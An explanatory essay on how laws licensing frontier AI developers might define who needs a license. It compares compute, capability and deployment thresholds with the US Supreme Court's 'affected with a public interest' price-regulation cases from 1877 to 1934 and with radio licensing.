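# Scope tests for licensing frontier AI developers: compute thresholds, deployment criteria and the public-interest precedent

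## What licensing is, and what a scope test must settle

A license is official permission that a person or organization must have before lawfully doing something. Governments require licenses for drivers, doctors, banks, airlines and power plants. Since 2023, some legislators, researchers and company executives have proposed licensing frontier AI developers too. The term "frontier model" usually refers to a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the best of its time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

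Most of the argument over these proposals concerns what a licensed developer should have to do, such as test its models, guard them against theft and report accidents. But lawmakers must first decide which developers need a license. The legal rule that determines this is called the scope test, and a good one is hard to write. From 1877 to 1934, American courts tried to define which businesses were "affected with a public interest", and therefore open to price regulation, before they gave up the phrase. Licensing frontier AI raises a similar question about a technology that changes within months.

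### Licenses and the regimes next to them

An applicant for a license must wait for an official's decision before acting, and the official can refuse. A registration requirement only makes a company give an agency its name and some facts, after which it can carry on. Under a disclosure requirement, the company publishes information or reports it to the government, on matters such as safety tests. An audit requirement has an outside body check the company's conduct against a standard. Price regulation limits what a business may charge, but the business doesn't need permission to operate. These other rules can all carry heavy fines, but only after a breach.

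In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues rank ways of securing compliance from least to most stringent: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can fine offenders and name them in public, and a license to deploy a model and perhaps to develop one. They think licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder approaches look inadequate.

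Labels are a poor guide to which regime a text creates. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to "register", but it also involves security risk assessments and inspections, and Anderljung and colleagues list it among regimes that require approval at the development stage. By contrast, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a "licensing system" as one in which developers register with a government body that then sets rules for training and deployment. It is safer to classify a regime by whether an official can stop the act before it begins than by what the text calls it.

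### The scope test and the grant standard

A licensing law has a scope test, which determines who needs a license, and a grant standard, which determines who gets one. For driving, the scope test covers anyone who drives a motor vehicle on a public road, and the grant standard is based on age, eyesight and a driving examination. Either part can fail on its own. If the law does not make clear whether an electric scooter is a motor vehicle, scooter riders do not know whether to apply, however good the examination is. If the examination is too easy, the roads are dangerous even though everybody knows who needs a license.

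An agency can work with a fairly loose grant standard, such as requiring the applicant to be a "fit and proper person", because an examiner has the file and can ask for more information. A loose scope test does more damage because the developer applies it first, alone, and if it wrongly decides it needs no license, the agency may never notice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) draw this lesson from an earlier AI rule in New York. They warn that "widespread null compliance" may result when the regulated company alone decides whether the rule applies to it.

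### What a scope test can attach to

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when. For frontier AI, there are at least five candidates for what or whom to regulate: the developer (say, a company above a certain revenue), the model (say, one with certain dangerous capabilities), its training, its release and its use.

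A regime can combine several of these. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would apply for one license to train a model there and another before offering the finished model to customers. A legislature could instead require a single license at the outset, with conditions that apply throughout the model's life, or a license only for deployment, with a review of how the developer trained the model. Anderljung and colleagues add that a license at either the training or the deployment stage could cover the activity or the company.

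Licensing only a model's release has the advantage of familiarity, since drug regulation similarly bars a company from selling a drug until it has been tested. The objection is that a model can do harm before release. Someone may steal or leak it, or the developer may spend months using it internally or testing it on crowdworkers. Some models may never be offered to the public, because the developer sells what they produce and keeps the model to itself. These objections also seem strong against similar forms of deployment licensing, such as a rule that covers only models with many users.

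The choice of test also determines when anyone can know whether the test is met, which Bommasani and colleagues call "determination time". A developer can estimate the computation a training run will need before the run starts, but it learns how the model performs on tests only once the model exists, and how many people use it only after release. A late answer is a nuisance for most regulation, but it can make a licensing requirement unworkable because the permission has to come before the act. For example, a law cannot sensibly require a license to *train* any model that later turns out to have ten million users.

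If a scope test attaches to an act, it can be hard to say where the act begins and ends. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill that its sponsors released as a discussion draft in June 2026, uses its definition of "development" to displace state laws, not to license anyone, but the definition illustrates the problem. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft defines "development" as acts that a developer performs or directs before deployment. The definition therefore depends on what counts as deployment, and it is debatable whether a company that gives a model to its own ten thousand employees has deployed it.

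### When a scope test is determinate

A scope test is determinate if it passes three checks: officials with the same facts reach the same answer (agreement), the actor can know the answer before acting (foresight), and the answer stays the same when the technique or corporate form changes (stability). A license for "gasoline carriages" would have passed the first two checks in 1905 but failed the third when electric cars spread. A license for any haulier with more than fifty trucks also fails the third, because a haulier with sixty can avoid it by splitting into two companies.

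Schuett traces the first two checks to constitutional principles in the European Union and the United States. The EU principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to ascertain their obligations and act accordingly. Under the American vagueness doctrine, a law violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court held in 1926. Stability is close to what Schuett calls flexibility, a definition's capacity to accommodate technical progress. He treats flexibility as good legislative practice without the same constitutional backing.

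Legal theorists have long discussed the same problem as a choice between rules and standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) defines a rule as a law under which one or more triggering facts lead to a determinate result, and gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. "Drive reasonably" is a standard. Two police officers with the same radar reading will agree on whether a driver broke the speed limit, but they may well disagree on whether the driver's speed was reasonable. The driver may learn whether it was only in court.

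*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. Kaplow treats this as separate from how complicated the law is. A tax table with forty lines is still a rule. A scope test for AI developers can therefore contain several conditions and exceptions and still be determinate, as long as they are settled in advance.

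On this account, licensing leans heavily towards rules, because a developer that needs permission beforehand gets little help from a law whose content is settled only afterwards. However, writing a precise rule takes effort once and brings a benefit each time someone applies it, so the effort is easier to justify for millions of drivers than for the small number of companies that train frontier models. An agency could instead tell each company individually whether it needs a license. Companies would then know in advance, but the answer would depend on the agency, and something other than a precise rule would have to ensure that officials agree.

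Even a rule with settled content has uncertain edges. In 1958 the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule banning vehicles from a park. An ordinary car falls in the rule's "core", while roller skates fall in a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. Hart later wrote of the "open texture" of general terms, meaning that no drafter can foresee and close off every such case. As Bix (1991) summarizes the view, a rule has a core of plain meaning, and its application often depends on the range of one general term. "Frontier model" is such a term. It covers a leading laboratory's newest flagship and excludes a spam filter, but a small model that a startup has trained on the flagship's outputs is a doubtful case.

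Hart meant the example partly as reassurance. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) explains that Hart was answering the American legal realists, who Hart thought had studied so many hard appeals that they underrated how often law gives a plain answer. One of the realists, Karl Llewellyn, had conceded that litigated cases were unusual, writing that they stood to the mass of disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". The same caution applies to any scope test known mainly through its court cases. Muddled precedents are some evidence that a test is indeterminate, but they don't include the businesses that never doubted their status.

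Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, offered a harder example. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller held that one still could not tell whether the ban covered it without knowing the ban's purpose. If he is right in general, the wording of a scope test is never enough to settle what it covers, and a developer would always have to guess how officials understood the law's purpose. For licensing, it seems better to side with Hart, treat the truck as banned, and admit that the rule covers something it should not. The drafter can then add an exception for memorials that everyone can read in advance.

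The truck example shows a problem of fit, which is how closely the actors a test covers match those the regime is meant to reach. Rules work by generalizing, as Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule picks out a feature that usually accompanies the harm, but that feature is sometimes present without the harm and sometimes absent where the harm occurs. In Schuett's terms, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating, given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. The speed limit is over-inclusive because it catches a careful driver at 70 on an empty road, and under-inclusive because it misses a reckless one at 60 in fog. A standard such as "drive reasonably" fits its purpose almost perfectly but gives drivers much less warning of what counts as a violation.

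Bommasani and colleagues note that AI thresholds can't match risks exactly, because most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp line, and because a threshold has to rest on what people can measure. They recommend starting from the law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups might exempt companies by headcount, but headcount would be a poor way to identify models that help with cyberattacks.

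### The licensing proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing frontier developers reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The Washington Times (2023) reported his suggestion that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities". His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) referred to licensing *or registration*, a much weaker commitment. Neither version settled which capabilities would count or who would measure them. A capability threshold might be made to work as a scope test for release, but as a test for development it runs into the problem of determination time, because nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not yet exist. By May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Altman's emphasis had moved to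 "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave the most detailed account of who would be covered. They target foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that are highly capable and *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because developers would have to do much of what they propose before anyone knows what a model can do. They exclude narrow systems, even one built to find toxic molecules, because they think more targeted law suits those better.

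They also say that this definition is too imprecise to regulate with. In an appendix, they consider three alternatives: a list of dangerous capabilities that an expert regulator would keep up to date, a threshold for training computation such as 10^26 operations, or a comparison with the most capable models already shown to be safe. They find none of these fully satisfying. They want a test that a developer can apply before it builds the model. Because they expect any definition to cover too much, they ask for broad and clear exemptions so that small and academic developers need not wonder whether the rules apply to them.

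The third proposal came from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, in a one-page framework for an AI law that Senator Blumenthal's office published in September 2023. It would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The separate conditions for a license are more concrete. They require programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. These conditions already form a recognizable standard for granting licenses, but the scope test for general-purpose models consists of the adjective "sophisticated" and the example of GPT-4. GPT-4 was the core case in Hart's sense, and newer models have long since surpassed it. The second category depends on how a model is used and could include a small vendor of door cameras. The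 framework also conflates registration with licensing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observed in its commentary that licensing AI firms appropriately would first require defining the key elements.

### The laws in force

No such licensing law has followed in the United States or the European Union. As of early October 2026, the main statutes that bind frontier developers there are the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, with New York's RAISE Act due to take effect in January 2027. These laws require such things as documentation, published safety policies and reports of serious incidents. None requires a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a general-purpose model.

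The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes close to requiring a license. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that it would prohibit the deployment of an advanced model in interstate or foreign commerce until the model met the bill's safety criteria. Under the June 2026 discussion draft, large frontier developers would have to hire a verification organization to audit them twice a year, but the auditor, rather than the developer, would need the license, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of March 2026 is a disclosure bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), and the June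 2026 executive order on reviewing models before release relies on voluntary participation.

The definitions in the disclosure statutes are still the best available evidence on scope tests for a license. Their drafters had to commit to words and numbers where the 2023 proposals could leave a gap, and companies now have to decide, with legal consequences, whether those definitions cover them. But they are an imperfect guide to licensing. A developer covered by mistake has to do extra paperwork under a disclosure law but could have to stop work under a licensing law, so a legislature can tolerate more over-inclusion in a disclosure law. Developers also have less to gain from restructuring a company or a training run to avoid a report than to avoid a license, so the definitions have not yet been tested against the stronger incentive.

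## Businesses affected with a public interest, 1877 to 1934

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1868, forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Business owners argued that laws capping their prices did this. The Supreme Court held that a state could control prices in businesses "affected with a public interest" but, at least in normal times, not in other businesses.

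The phrase "affected with a public interest" was a constitutional limit on legislatures, not a statutory definition. Each state wrote its own law, often stating clearly whom it covered, and judges later used the phrase to decide whether the state had the power to pass it. A warehouse owner could know that a price law applied to him without knowing whether it was valid.

### Hale's wharf and the London wine warehouses

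The phrase "affected with a public interest" comes from Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century Lord Chief Justice of England, whose treatise on ports the U.S. Supreme Court quoted at length two hundred years later. Hale wrote that a man may ordinarily set up a wharf or crane in a port and charge whatever his customers will agree to. But if everyone who comes to the port has to use one wharf, either because the Crown has licensed no other or because the port is new and no other has been built, the charges must be "reasonable and moderate". Hale considered such a wharf to be affected with a public interest and no longer a matter of private right only, like a street that a man lays out on his own land for new houses.

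This passage contains several reasons for limiting a price. The Crown may have granted an exclusive license, the owner may have no competitor, or the owner may have opened the property to the public, as with the street. At a port's only wharf, it makes little difference which reason justifies the limit. Much of the later difficulty came from businesses to which only some of these reasons applied.

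English judges applied the passage in *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810). The London Dock Company stored imported wine at rates it agreed with the importers. It then obtained permission under a new customs law to store wine on which the importer had not yet paid duty. No other warehouse in the port had this permission, and the company claimed the right to charge what it liked. Lord Ellenborough accepted that in general "every man may fix what price he pleases upon his own property". But if the public has a right to use the premises for some purpose and the owner has a monopoly for that purpose, the owner must serve on reasonable terms. He thought a "virtual monopoly" of this kind of storage in that place was enough. He added that the limit might no longer apply if the Crown gave other warehouses the same permission and importers again had a choice.

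The company in *Allnutt* got its monopoly from an Act of Parliament, so the case could support a rule limiting the prices of monopolists or a rule limiting the prices of businesses to which the government had given a privilege. In 1877 the majority and the dissent in the US Supreme Court both relied on *Allnutt*.

### The Chicago grain elevators

In the 1870s grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way to the East Coast. It was stored there in huge warehouses, called elevators because steam machinery lifted the grain out of boats and rail cars into bins. The largest held a million bushels. Since it was impractical to keep each farmer's grain apart, the warehouses mixed grain of the same grade and issued receipts for it. In 1874 nine firms controlled Chicago's fourteen elevators. They agreed on their storage rates every year and published them in January. The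 collusion began before 1874. According to American Heritage, five firms already dominated the trade in 1868, and each owned a share of the others.

An Illinois statute of 1871 required a license for any warehouse that stored grain in bulk, mixed the grain of different owners and stood in a city of at least 100,000 people. The applicant had to post a $10,000 bond, and a court could revoke the license for breaking the law. The statute also capped the charge for storage and handling at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each fifteen days after that. The scope test left little room for dispute, because anyone could check Chicago's population and whether a warehouse mixed its grain.

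Munn & Scott did not take out a license and kept charging more than the law allowed. An Illinois court fined the firm $100. The firm appealed up to the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the law 7–2 in *Munn v. Illinois* on March 1, 1877, according to Oxford University Press's notes on the case.

Chief Justice Morrison Waite began by noting that governments in England and America had long regulated ferries, cabs, bakers, millers and innkeepers and set maximum charges for them, and that nobody had supposed this necessarily took property without due process. Drawing on Hale, he wrote that property becomes clothed with a public interest when used so as to make it "of public consequence, and affect the community at large". An owner who puts property to such a use in effect grants the public an interest in that use and must accept control for as long as it continues. Waite concluded that the elevators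 met Hale's description if any business could, because they stood in the "gateway of commerce", took a toll on every bushel, and together might amount to a virtual monopoly.

Waite also held that if any state of facts could justify the law, the Court had to presume that those facts existed, and that people who feared an abuse of the power should "resort to the polls, not to the courts". Because the state would win the doubtful cases, the looseness of "affected with a public interest" hardly mattered until later justices stopped giving states the benefit of the doubt.

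Justice Stephen Field dissented, arguing that the majority had removed the limit it claimed to apply. The Illinois constitution had declared all grain elevators "public warehouses", but Field replied that a tailor's shop would still be private if a state called it a public workshop. He argued that the public has an interest in cloth, machinery, books and above all housing, so on Waite's reasoning a legislature could set every rent in the state and the price of everything "from a calico gown to a city mansion".

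Field offered a narrower rule, that a government may fix an owner's price only where it has given the owner some privilege. A ferry had its charter, a cab driver had a reserved stand on a public street, and the London Dock Company had its exclusive permission from Parliament, but Illinois had given Munn & Scott nothing. This rule would have been much easier to apply than Waite's test, but it forced Field into some awkward explanations. States had always capped interest rates on private loans, for example, so Field had to argue that charging interest was also a privilege, because the common law had once banned it altogether. He had no such explanation for bread, which some cities had priced by law, and denied that legislatures had the power to fix its price.

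Field readily accepted safety regulation. A city could require thick walls or theater fire exits, or ban the storage of explosives, without controlling the owner's prices. Later cases kept this distinction. The dispute over "public interest" was about prices and wages, and for most of the period it did not affect the state's power to license a business to protect health, safety or honesty.

### Elevators with competitors, and fire insurance

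In 1888, New York capped the charge for elevating, weighing and discharging grain at five-eighths of a cent a bushel. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that law in *Budd v. New York* (1892) and reaffirmed *Munn*. *Brass v. Stoeser* (1894) concerned an elevator in rural North Dakota. The state's 1891 act covered elevators that stored other people's grain, but not those that an owner built only for his own. The Court saw no substantial difference from the Chicago and New York cases.

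The evidence in *Brass*, by contrast, showed keen competition throughout North Dakota. About six hundred elevators stood along the Great Northern Railroad in the state, and two of them competed with the defendant's at the same station. If *Brass* was right, a business did not need to be a monopoly to be affected with a public interest. The Court did not rest its decision on the possible argument that a farmer with a loaded wagon had little real choice of station.

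In *German Alliance Insurance Co. v. Lewis* (1914), the Court let Kansas regulate the price of fire insurance, although insurers had no franchise or monopoly and the public had no legal right to demand a policy. Justice Joseph McKenna reasoned that insurance differs from ordinary trade because the contracts depend on one another. Each customer pays into a common fund that spreads the cost of fires across the country. One objection was that this reasoning would open every human activity to price control. McKenna answered that the Court had tried to confine its decision to insurance, which gave no guidance for later cases about other businesses.

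Later U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about why insurance had qualified. In *Tyson & Brother v. Banton* (1927), Justice George Sutherland followed McKenna and emphasized the common fund, while Justice Harlan Stone emphasized that insurers agreed on rates in advance, which had suppressed competition much as in Chicago. Justice Owen Roberts, writing for the Court in 1934, cited the agreed rates and added that almost everybody needs insurance. Each explanation would extend the category to different businesses.

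### The Court narrows the phrase

During the 1920s a majority of the justices began striking down price laws. The first important case was *Wolff Packing Co. v. Industrial Court* (1923). Kansas had set up a tribunal to settle labor disputes in essential industries by compulsory arbitration, with powers that extended to wages at a meat-packing company. The Court held that the state could not do this. Chief Justice William Howard Taft tried to clarify the category of public-interest businesses by dividing it into three classes.

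Taft put railroads and utilities in one class because they held a public grant that obliged them to serve everyone. He put inns, cabs and grist mills in another because the law had treated them as exceptional since the earliest times. A lawyer could identify businesses in these two classes by looking for a charter or a tradition. The third class contained businesses that had started out private but had "risen to be" public, because they had come to hold "such a peculiar relation to the public" that regulation followed. It included grain elevators, fire insurance and nearly every other business whose status was likely to be litigated. Taft described the outcome for this class but gave no test for deciding which businesses belonged in it.

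*Tyson* showed how little the classes helped. In 1922 New York declared that the price of admission to theaters and other amusements was "a matter affected with a public interest". It required ticket brokers to hold a license and barred them from reselling a ticket for more than fifty cents above the printed price. The Court upheld the license requirement in *Weller v. New York* (1925). In *Tyson*, a broker that sold about 300,000 tickets a year challenged the price limit, and the Court struck it down by five votes to four.

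Sutherland, writing for the majority, conceded that Hale's phrase "furnishes at best an indefinite standard", and that attempts to define it had mostly produced paraphrases that themselves needed explaining. The New York declaration covered every paid public entertainment, so he asked whether all of them were affected with a public interest, including lectures, baseball games and "the lowly merry-go-round". He saw no limit to price-fixing if they were. A business qualified only if its owner had devoted it to a public use, and a theater owner had not. It was not enough that the business was large or that the public cared about it. A legislature's declaration could not settle the matter, because courts could always examine the facts behind it.

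The dissenters focused on the brokers instead. Manhattan had about sixty first-class theaters. Brokers bought seats for eight weeks ahead, often before the producer had chosen a cast, and so controlled most of the best seats, usually the first fifteen rows. Stone thought this put them in the same position as the Chicago warehouses, between the producer and a public that had no other way to buy. Justice Edward Sanford agreed, and borrowed Waite's image of the gateway. Both sides accepted *Munn*. They disagreed largely about whether "the business" was entertainment or ticket brokerage, a question the phrase "affected with a public interest" did not settle.

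Two dissents attacked the test itself. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called the idea of devotion to a public use "little more than a fiction intended to beautify what is disagreeable to the sufferers". He thought a legislature with enough public opinion behind it could restrict any business unless the Constitution expressly forbade the restriction. States had banned lotteries and wine, both once respectable, without anyone showing that the owners had dedicated them to the public. Stone found the phrase "affected with a public interest" "too vague and illusory to carry us very far". It had become a name for whichever businesses courts had already allowed states to regulate, so he considered it circular as a test of which businesses states could regulate.

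Two similar decisions followed. New Jersey required employment agencies to hold a license, and its labor commissioner refused one to an agent named Ribnik because he proposed to charge jobseekers too much. In *Ribnik v. McBride* (1928), the Court held that Ribnik was a private broker and that the state could not control his fees, even through licensing. In *Williams v. Standard Oil* (1929), it struck down a Tennessee law on gasoline prices because it considered gasoline an ordinary commodity. Sutherland now described the rule that states could not fix prices for businesses outside the public-interest category as "settled by recent decisions".

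### A license to make ice

*New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) is the closest of these cases to a modern licensing dispute because it concerned entry into a business rather than prices. A 1925 Oklahoma law declared the manufacture and sale of ice a public business and required a license for it. The state's Corporation Commission could refuse a license if existing plants met the local need. Liebmann began building an ice plant in Oklahoma City without a license, and a licensed competitor sued to stop him.

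The Court sided with Liebmann. Sutherland wrote that the ice business was as private as that of "the grocer, the dairyman, the butcher, the baker". A state could still license such a business to keep out the incompetent or the dishonest, as New York had done with ticket brokers. Oklahoma's law, however, could keep out even a competent newcomer if the town already had enough ice. The majority thought a state could do that only if the business was affected with a public interest.

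Justice Louis Brandeis, in a dissent that Stone joined, treated the question as one of fact. In Oklahoma's climate people needed ice to keep food, few households could yet afford a mechanical refrigerator, and a legislature might reasonably conclude that duplicate plants in a small market were wasteful. He argued that the idea of a separate category of public-interest businesses "rests upon historical error", since the state could regulate any business where the public needed protection. He is better remembered for remarking that a single state may serve as a laboratory for social and economic experiments. Brandeis argued that the Constitution left Oklahoma free to try its law, without claiming that the law was wise.

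When a law limits who may enter a business, the reason for refusing an applicant matters as much as the label "license". If *Liebmann* had involved a refusal over dirty water or unsafe ammonia tanks, the phrase "affected with a public interest" would probably never have come up.

### The nine-cent quart of milk

Milk prices collapsed at the start of the Depression. By early 1933 New York farmers were getting little more than half of what milk cost them to produce. A legislative committee heard 254 witnesses and wrote a 473-page report, and the legislature then created a Milk Control Board with power to fix prices. The board ordered stores to charge nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, effectively giving the bread away, and a court convicted him of a misdemeanor.

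Nebbia's lawyers argued, with good precedents, that a state could fix prices only in a public utility or a natural monopoly, and that dairying was neither. Roberts, writing for a majority of five in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), agreed that dairying was not a public utility. He also accepted that nobody had suggested a monopoly and that the trade did not depend on a public grant. He upheld the conviction anyway, because he rejected the premise that the Constitution gave prices any special protection.

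Roberts reviewed the supposed criteria. He rejected a franchise as the test because Munn & Scott had none, and monopoly because there were six hundred elevators in *Brass*. He concluded that there was "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest". The phrase meant only that an industry was, for adequate reason, subject to control for the public good. From then on, a price law would stand if it had a reasonable relation to a proper purpose and was neither arbitrary nor discriminatory. He reread *Wolff*, *Tyson*, *Ribnik* and *Williams* as decisions that the particular laws had been arbitrary, though that reasoning is hard to find in Sutherland's opinions.

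Justice James McReynolds dissented for four justices. If the phrase meant only that the public had a serious concern in a business, he wrote, then Waite's careful comparison of the elevators with ferries and mills "would have been pointless". He argued that a right is not a right if it lasts only until the legislature finds it inconvenient. He also criticized the idea that an emergency could justify the law, because it was unclear how anybody would recognize one. He asked whether trouble in a single county would be enough, and whether the emergency and the fixed price would end if half the cattle died three days after the law took effect. His economic objection was strong. The order set a minimum price for what stores charged but not for what farmers received, so it was unclear how higher milk prices in Rochester would help farmers.

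| Case | Business | Criterion the Court relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Munn* (1877) | Chicago grain elevators | Use "of public consequence"; virtual monopoly | Price cap upheld |
| *Budd* (1892) | New York grain elevators | Likeness to *Munn* | Price cap upheld |
| *Brass* (1894) | North Dakota grain elevators | Likeness to *Munn*, despite competition | Price cap upheld |
| *German Alliance* (1914) | Fire insurance | Interdependent contracts and a common fund | Rate regulation upheld |
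| *Wolff* (1923) | Meat packing | Ordinary trade with no peculiar relation to the public | Wage-fixing struck down |
| *Tyson* (1927) | Theater ticket resale | No devotion to a public use | Price limit struck down |
| *Ribnik* (1928) | Employment agencies | Private brokerage | Fee control struck down |
| *Williams* (1929) | Gasoline | Ordinary commodity | Price-fixing struck down |
| *New State Ice* (1932) | Ice manufacture | Ordinary private business | License based on local need struck down |
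| *Nebbia* (1934) | Milk | No special category needed; reasonable means to a public purpose | Minimum price upheld |

### Why the criteria did not settle cases

Monopoly fits the cases better than the other candidate explanations. It explains *Munn* directly, and it also explains the fire insurance case if agreed prices count as a form of monopoly. It fails in *Brass*, where the state won even though the business had many competitors, and probably in *Tyson*, where the state lost even though the brokers controlled the good seats.

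Necessity did not explain the Court's decisions well. People need food and shelter more than they need fire insurance, yet the Court allowed price control for insurance and refused it for food and, outside emergencies, for rents. In *Tyson*, Sutherland used the importance of food against the state, arguing that if a legislature could not set the price of bread, it could hardly set the price of amusement. A few years later, the New York Court of Appeals had to uphold the milk law without contradicting the ice decision, and one of its reasons was that milk was the greater family necessity. That may well be true, but no earlier case had established how necessary a product or service had to be to justify regulation.

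As Field had seen, a public grant was easy to verify, because a railroad either had a charter or didn't. But the Court had upheld price limits on warehouses and insurers that had received nothing from the state, so lacking a grant did not exempt a business from them. An ordinary business license did not count as a grant. Sutherland held that a licensed theater was still free to turn people away.

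The justices disagreed about which trades had historically been regulated. Waite listed bakers among the trades that governments had regulated since time immemorial. In 1923 Taft kept millers on the list but wrote that nobody since the adoption of the Constitution had supposed a state could fix a baker's prices. The justices also disagreed about whether a lack of precedent mattered. Waite thought it unimportant that the grain elevator law had no precedent, since the business was new. Sutherland thought it significant that no legislature had ever set theater ticket prices, although Londoners had rioted over them in 1809.

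In practice, a court first decided that a state could regulate a business and then announced that the owner had dedicated it to a public use, so the dedication could not be what decided the case. Dedication was supposed to be the owner's own act, and therefore knowable in advance, but Munn & Scott denied having dedicated anything. They had built their elevator in 1862, nine years before the statute, and Waite told them that they had entered the business subject to the risk of regulation. Sutherland himself called the owner's grant a "legal fiction".

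Even a better list would have left two problems. The Court never ranked the criteria, so a justice who found monopoly but no public grant, or necessity but no tradition, could rule either way and cite good authority. The phrase also applied to "a business" without any rule for how broadly to describe one. New York's price limit looked sweeping as a rule about entertainment but modest as a rule about ticket brokers. In a 1930 history of the phrase, Walton Hamilton, an economist on the Yale law faculty, reached a similar diagnosis starting from its origins. He found that words Hale had used about particular wharves and cranes had become a general category, and that lawyers were now searching them for a meaning Hale had never put there.

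### Which checks the test failed

Judges often disagreed about which businesses were "affected with a public interest." Supreme Court justices reviewing the same record split five to four over theater tickets and again over milk. State courts had split too. New York's highest court upheld the ticket law, while courts in California and Illinois struck down similar ones. Litigated cases overstate the disagreement, and Sutherland could name businesses that the phrase "obviously" covered, such as railroads, telegraph companies and ferries. Some of the disagreement was also about how far courts should defer to legislatures, which a more precise phrase would not have resolved. But a scope test is most needed in doubtful cases, and in those the phrase did little to predict how a court would rule.

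The public-interest test also failed to tell businesses in advance whether they could be regulated. Munn & Scott found out whether Illinois could regulate them fifteen years after they built their elevator. Before Nebbia's case, the Supreme Court had used the dairyman as an example of someone in an essentially private business, in a 1932 opinion that Roberts joined. A careful grocer who read that opinion in 1933 would have concluded that the milk order was void, and he would have been convicted for acting on that conclusion.

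The test did better on stability. It was applied to wharves, then to steam-powered elevators, telephones and electric power without amendment, and changes in how a company was organized made little difference to it. Its vagueness helped, because wording that did not specify a technology did not become outdated when the technology changed.

### What can be said for it

The best defense of the test is that for a time it did what its supporters wanted, which was to put some limit, even an unclear one, on the state's power over ordinary shopkeepers. Under it, Kansas could not set a meat packer's wages, and Oklahoma could not shut out a new ice company to protect the existing ones. McReynolds was right that *Nebbia* removed most of that protection. The test Roberts put in its place was more predictable mainly because the legislature would now nearly always win.

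A second defense of the test draws on one of its critics, Justice Stone. He argued in *Tyson* that in all the cases upholding price laws, something had seriously weakened competition and left large numbers of buyers or sellers at a disadvantage in bargaining. The cause might be a legal monopoly, a position at the gateway of commerce, rates that sellers agreed among themselves, or a wartime housing shortage. This explains the results much better than "devotion to a public use" does, and suggests that the judges were often responding to a real problem but describing it badly. *Brass* is hard to fit into this account, unless one counts the farmer's dependence on his nearest station.

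If the Court had openly adopted Stone's account, judges would at least have known what evidence to ask for. They would still have had to decide how weak competition must be, and in which market. Three elevators at a country station might be a competitive market or a small cartel, and the fifteen best rows of a theater might or might not be a market. Although the answers would have been matters of degree, the parties could have argued about prices and market shares instead of Hale.

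The drafter of a licensing statute has more freedom than these judges had. The Court was trying to find a permanent boundary in the Constitution for every trade in every state, so it could not just pick a number. Illinois could pick one, and it chose a threshold of 100,000 inhabitants. Nobody in *Munn* disputed that Chicago had more than that.

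## Later public-interest tests for licenses, utilities and common carriers

After *Nebbia*, courts let legislatures decide which firms were affected with a public interest, as Macey and Richardson recount in *The Public Law of Public Utilities*. Legislators kept the phrase "public interest" and wrote it into statutes. Some statutes required an agency to license applicants who would serve the public interest, and others, as courts read them, made the public interest part of the definition of a utility. The phrase has caused much less trouble as a standard for granting licenses than as a scope test.

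Felix Frankfurter, who taught public utility law at Harvard before he joined the Supreme Court, had drawn roughly this distinction for his students. Macey and Richardson quote him as saying that the subject came down to what counts as a "public calling" and how much the law should control one. In 1943 he wrote the Court's main opinion on radio licenses.

### Radio licenses

A 1912 law required radio stations to have a license but gave the Secretary of Commerce no real power to refuse one. In 1926 a federal court held that he also could not make stations stay on their assigned frequencies. Almost two hundred new stations went on the air over the following months, and many interfered with each other's signals. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which it replaced with the Communications Act of 1934.

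Both acts forbade anyone to transmit by radio without a license. This was a good scope test because transmitting is a physical act that a station owner knows about in advance and an inspector with a receiver can detect. The standard for granting a license was much looser. The agency, from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), was to issue one if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress took these words from utility law, under which a railroad or gas company often needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" before it could build a line. The applicant had to show that the public needed the new service, and existing companies could argue that it didn't. Oklahoma's ice law in *New State Ice* had worked in much the same way.

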